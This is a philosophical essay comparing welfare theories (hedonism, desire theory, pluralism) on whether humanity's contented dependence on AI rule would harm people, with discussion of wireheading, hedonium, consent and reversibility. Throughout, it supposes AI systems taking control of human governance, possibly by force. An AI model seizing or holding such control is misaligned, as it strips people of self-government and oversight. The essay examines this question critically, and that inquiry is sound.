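Most people find hedonium repellent. If AI systems were more likely than voters to build it, total hedonism would favour handing control to them as soon as possible. It therefore offers little support to people who object to dependence because they want humanity to run its own affairs.

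Hedonists about welfare don't have to be total hedonists. They could deny that a future with more pleasure is always better, and say that a good future needs only enough pleasure.

### How much pleasure would be enough

Most people don't think they have failed just because their lives could have been more pleasant. A hedonist might similarly say that a future is good enough if everyone in it has a very pleasant life, and that nobody is obliged to produce more pleasure. This makes wireheading and hedonium optional, but it doesn't make wireheading worse than gardening, since the wirehead has enough pleasure too. This hedonist therefore still has no answer to the charge that the defence proves too much.

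It is also hard to say how much pleasure is enough. If people in contented dependence average 75 on a scale from 0 to 100, their lives are good enough with a threshold of 70, but they would need implants to meet a threshold of 90. Someone who chooses 70 because it lets people keep living as they do has chosen it for a reason that doesn't come from hedonism.

The absence of suffering would be a less arbitrary place to stop. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes "minimalist" views, on which things make a life better only by removing or preventing what is bad in it. On these views, a completely untroubled life could not be improved. But minimalists aren't hedonists, because they don't count pleasure as good in itself. Their view also gives no reason to prefer a life with gardens to wireheading. People with gardens still grieve for their parents, so on a minimalist view a wirehead who never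 felt grief would be better off.

Another possibility is that each extra unit of pleasure adds less to the value of the future, so that the total approaches a ceiling. A simple formula with this property is

$$V = \frac{x}{x+k},$$

where $x$ is the amount of pleasure, $V$ is the value of the future and $k$ determines how quickly it nears the ceiling of 1. If $k$ is 1, the contented humans' 100 units are worth 0.990 and hedonium's 5,000 are worth 0.9998, so contented dependence is nearly ideal. If $k$ is 10,000, the two values are about 0.01 and 0.33, and dependence is again a huge waste. Nothing about how pleasure feels tells us what $k$ should be.

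Forethought raises a further difficulty. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity can make only a tiny difference to the total. The curve is almost straight over such a small range. With a million units of pleasure elsewhere and $k$ still at 1, hedonium would again add about fifty times as much value as contented humans.

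A ceiling on humanity's own contribution avoids this problem. But if good and bad things count separately, each with its own ceiling, Forethought calculates that using even one part in $10^{22}$ of our resources for bad things could keep the future from being half as good as the best one. A hedonist would have to subtract the bad from the good before applying a low ceiling to the result. Forethought accepts that such a view could make a very good future easy to reach, but thinks that only a few views do this and that this one has serious problems of its own.

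### Caring only about people who exist

A person-affecting hedonist has a better reason to reject hedonium. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality is "in favour of making people happy but indifferent about making happy people". If Narveson is right, the empty galaxies are no loss, because nobody is worse off for never having existed. MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, rejects this view, though Michael Plant complains in his review of *What We Owe the Future* that MacAskill dismisses it quickly.

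But this hedonist still has a reason to wirehead people, as the earlier example showed. If AI systems could do it safely but left people in their gardens instead, they would deprive them of pleasure, and losses to people who exist are what matter on a person-affecting view.

A strict version of the view also makes dependence too easy to defend. A century or two of AI rule, like a large change in energy policy, would affect who was born, so probably nobody alive by then would have existed under human rule. This would be true whether those people were happy and had gardens or led drab lives that were barely worth living. A hedonist who says that dependence is harmless because it makes nobody worse off would therefore have to say the same about a much bleaker form of it.

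### What pluralists have to count

Pluralists can answer the charge by pointing out that people in contented dependence have friends and understand a good deal about the world, while the wirehead has nobody to talk to and nothing to do. But they are then no longer defending dependence on the ground that it feels as good as life today. They must argue that dependent people still have everything that makes a life go well, and whether that is true depends on which things other than pleasure make a life go well.

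One could reasonably leave collective self-government off a list of what benefits individuals, because each voter's share of it is already tiny, but achievement is harder to leave off. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom suggests that people could create "artificial purpose" for each other. Astral Codex Ten's review gives an example in which one person arranges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb makes a real difference to someone. The reviewer finds this a little gimmicky.

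The same review suggests that politics could still give a purpose to people who lack nothing else. Even a society with perfect technology would have open questions, such as whether to let mountaineers enter zones where nobody can rescue them. People who govern themselves would have to debate and settle these questions. In contented dependence the AI systems would settle them, so people who lost control would also lose one of the few kinds of achievement that remain possible in abundance.

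A pluralist can admit these losses and say the gains outweigh them. Bostrom argues that lives in his utopia might have enough pleasure and beauty to make up for a shortage of meaning. Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, objects that we can't know whether they do without an account of how to weigh the different goods in a life against each other. The simplest account is that we add them up.

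### Lopsided lives

Adding up the goods in a life has strange results. Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, calls a life lopsided if it contains very little of some goods and a great deal of others. Most of the examples are lives with no pleasure and a lot of pain, but with any amount of knowledge, love and friendship. It seems there must be some limit to how good such a life can be for the person living it, but if goods simply add up, there is none. Pain might lower someone's welfare by 1,000 units, but a million units of knowledge would still give them a splendid life.

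A wirehead has a great deal of pleasure but no friendship or achievement. Suppose a gardener gets 100 units of welfare from pleasure, 60 from friendship and 40 from achievement, for a total of 200. The wirehead has a better life if pleasure alone contributes more than 200. We can always imagine a wirehead with enough pleasure, or a long enough life, to exceed that total. A pluralist who adds up goods therefore still recommends wireheading, but requires more pleasure for it than a hedonist would.

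To avoid this, a pluralist could set a minimum. Perhaps nobody with less than 50 hours of friendship a year can have more than a fairly good life, while for everyone else more pleasure always makes life better. Pummer objects that thresholds like this make welfare "hypersensitive" to tiny differences. Suppose two people are equally blissful, but one has exactly 50 hours of friendship a year and the other has one minute less. If we keep increasing their pleasure by the same amount, the first person's life gets better without limit, while the second's never becomes more than fairly good.

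It may not help to say that the threshold is vague. According to one theory of vagueness, there is a precise threshold but we can't know where it is. According to another, it is definitely true that there is a precise threshold, but there is no fact about where it is. On both theories, a tiny difference somewhere would have an enormous effect.

A pluralist could instead limit how much any one good can contribute. In Pummer's illustration, goods other than pleasure can add at most 1,000 to the welfare of a painless life with 100 units of pleasure. Five units of these goods add 300, 200 units add 999, 500 units add 999.99 and 20 million units add 999.999. Pummer finds it implausible that going from 5 units to 200 would make an enormous difference when going from 500 to 20 million would make almost none.

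If we apply the same limit to pleasure, 20 million units of bliss are hardly better than 500. This seems easier to accept, because many people doubt that the millionth hour of the same bliss adds much. But a limit rules out the chair only if ordinary happiness comes close to that limit. If the gardener's pleasure adds 300 and everything else adds 100, a wirehead whose pleasure adds 999 is far better off. The gardener is better off only if ordinary pleasure adds much more, say 950, for a total of 1,050.

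A limit that low makes it harder to claim that the pleasures of dependence compensate for its losses. If happiness already contributes 950 out of a possible 1,000 to people's lives, AI systems can add at most 50, so losing 60 units of achievement would leave people worse off overall.

Goods could also interact, so that each is worth little without the others. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) considered a hybrid theory of this kind, which adds that pleasure in many things other than goods such as knowledge and love has no value. On this view, the wirehead's pleasure is worthless because it is not pleasure in anything worthwhile.

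A simple way to represent interaction between goods is to multiply them instead of adding them. Forethought uses this model for the value of the future as a whole, to show how one flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent outcome. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors has an average of 0.78, but the product is only 0.021. If we apply the model to a single life, a wirehead who scores zero for friendship has zero welfare, however much pleasure they feel.

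But multiplication can count just as heavily against dependence. If control is one of the factors and people in contented dependence score 0.1 on it because they control only their private lives, their welfare is a tenth of what it would be with full control. Multiplication also doesn't rule out every kind of wireheading. Suppose a wirehead has a million units of pleasure and scores 0.001 for friendship because a real friend sends one birthday card a year. The product is 1,000, while a gardener with 100 units of pleasure and a perfect score for friendship gets 100. The card is another tiny difference with an enormous effect, so a pluralist who multiplies also needs to limit what pleasure can contribute.

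Pummer thinks these difficulties may lead us back to simple theories such as hedonism, which easily explains why a life of agony cannot be a great one. The wirehead case weakens this argument, because if there is also a limit to how good a life of bliss and nothing else can be, hedonism can't explain it. Pummer mentions similar limits for lives without rationality or satisfied desires but doesn't explore them. The intuition about agony is stronger than the one about bliss, which gives hedonism some advantage. But if hedonists want to say that no amount of very mild pleasure could be better than a thousand years of ecstasy, they face the same choice between a sharp threshold and a limit on what long life can add.

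### Desires that fit the condition

On a desire theory of welfare, contented dependence is bad for anyone who wants humanity to govern itself, whether or not they feel the loss. Many people now want this, but their great-grandchildren may want only what AI systems can give them. Forethought warns that people could engineer their own preferences and those of their offspring so that they were highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances". A desire theorist would seem to have to say that these people had lost nothing, and to say the same of people raised from childhood to want wireheading. Defending dependence on the grounds that people have what they want would therefore also justify wireheading.

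Desire theorists can try to protect the desires people already have. The essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* imagines a pill that would make a happy person abandon their career, goals and loved ones but increase their lifetime well-being, even if well-being is measured by satisfied desires. It suggests that taking the pill could be worse for someone who would rather honour their present attachments.

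A desire theory could explain why it would be wrong to alter the desires of people who value self-government today. It doesn't help with people born into dependence, who never had those desires. To find fault with their lives, a desire theorist would have to discount desires that arose in the wrong way. But every child's desires come partly from the people and institutions that raise them, so the theorist would have to say which influences are acceptable. One plausible requirement is that people can question what they want and act on the answer. People in contented dependence could question whether AI systems should rule, but they couldn't act on their answer. If that makes their lives worse, autonomy matters as well as satisfied desires, and the theory has become a kind of pluralism.

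### The verdicts side by side

The table assumes that the wireheading is safe and lasts a lifetime, and that people in contented dependence are somewhat happier than people today.

| Theory | Contented dependence | Wireheading | Hedonium in place of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total hedonism | Better than today, but a catastrophe if it rules out hedonium | Better than dependence, but still far short of hedonium | The best outcome |
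| Hedonism that asks only for enough pleasure | Good enough | Good enough | Acceptable, but nobody has to build it |
| Person-affecting hedonism | No loss to existing people | Better for them than dependence | No reason to build it, and worse for anyone who dies early |
| Desire theory | Bad for people who want control, fine for people who don't | Bad for people who don't want it, fine for people who do | Has no welfare unless it has desires |
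| Pluralism that adds up goods | Some loss if control or achievement counts, but pleasure can outweigh it | Better, given enough pleasure | Better, if welfare also adds up across beings |
| Pluralism with limits, counting control and achievement | A real loss, which may be severe | Poor | Poor |
| Pluralism with limits, counting neither | No loss | Poor | Poor |

The last row is most useful to someone who wants to say that dependence does no harm and wireheading does a great deal. It avoids the charge of proving too much, because wireheads and hedonium lack friendship and knowledge, while people in contented dependence can have both. But its defenders need to explain why friendship and knowledge belong on the list when control and achievement don't. They can't appeal to how good dependent lives feel, since the same appeal would support wireheading.

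A desire theorist can also distinguish AI rule from wireheading, but only while people happen to want the first and not the second.

### Consent and a way back

None of these verdicts depends on how people came to live as they do. Yet many people would object much more strongly to wireheading someone by force than to letting an adult choose it, and would mind dependence less if humanity could later reverse it. A strict hedonist can explain both reactions as caution, since people usually know better than others do what they will enjoy, and those in power make mistakes.

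We can test whether caution is the whole explanation by imagining a woman whose life the wire would certainly make far better. She refuses it, but a surgeon fits it while she is asleep, and she wakes up delighted. Most people would still think the surgeon had wronged her. That suggests consent matters in itself, but it need not be part of her welfare. A hedonist who accepts that people have rights can say that the operation benefited her and was still wrong, but would not object if she had chosen the wire herself. This hedonist could also condemn AI systems for taking control by force, without claiming that it made anyone's life worse.

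Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, goes further in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. He cares whether people reached a good future through their own efforts, and would think less of the same future if a hidden "puppet master" had steered them there, even if they never found out. People in such a future might readily consent to it, because the puppet master could have made them want to agree.

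The post *AI Welfare* makes a similar point about AI systems designed to serve humans willingly. An authoritarian ruler can shape what subjects want, limit their alternatives, and then treat their agreement as proof that the arrangement is legitimate. In a democratic relationship, people under someone's power can challenge the rules and help revise them. The same test applies if AI systems rule humans, and contented dependence fails it even when people accept the arrangement willingly.

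Keeping a way back is easier to explain as a safeguard. Let $q$ be the probability that dependence is a mistake, $r$ the probability that people would notice and reverse it if it were, $L$ the loss they would avoid and $c$ the cost of keeping the option, such as training engineers whom nobody currently needs. As a safeguard, the option is worth keeping if

$$q\,r\,L > c.$$

If there is a 10% chance that depending on AI is a mistake, a 50% chance of correcting that mistake, and a loss of 1,000 if it isn't corrected, the option to reverse the decision is worth 50, which justifies giving up 20 to keep it. But people who feel wonderful have little reason to look for a mistake. If contentment lowers the chance of correction to 1%, the option is worth only 1. A wirehead with an off switch within reach has the same problem, because they might use it if they were in pain or bored, but not if they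 had lost something they no longer missed.

Being able to reverse a choice is not always good. Some mountaineers want to climb Everest with no possibility of rescue, because the danger is part of what makes the climb worthwhile to them. Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen if one of them falls into a crevasse and shouts that they regret it, and whether it should be legal to set out without a safe word that summons help. People also marry and have children partly to commit themselves. If losing a way back were bad in itself, all these commitments would involve a loss, but few people see them that way.

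Permanent dependence differs from these cases because the people who choose it also choose for everyone born later. Nobody consents to the society they are born into, but people today can try to change theirs. If dependence were reversible, each generation could accept AI rule or end it, which is the closest that later generations could come to consenting.

John Locke imagined a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with someone he longs to see. He wakes and stays gladly, not knowing that the door is locked. According to a hedonist, the lock does him no harm unless he tries the door. If he had locked it himself and thrown away the key, many people would say that was his own business. It would be different if he had children in that room, because they would have to spend their lives there whether or not they wanted to leave.
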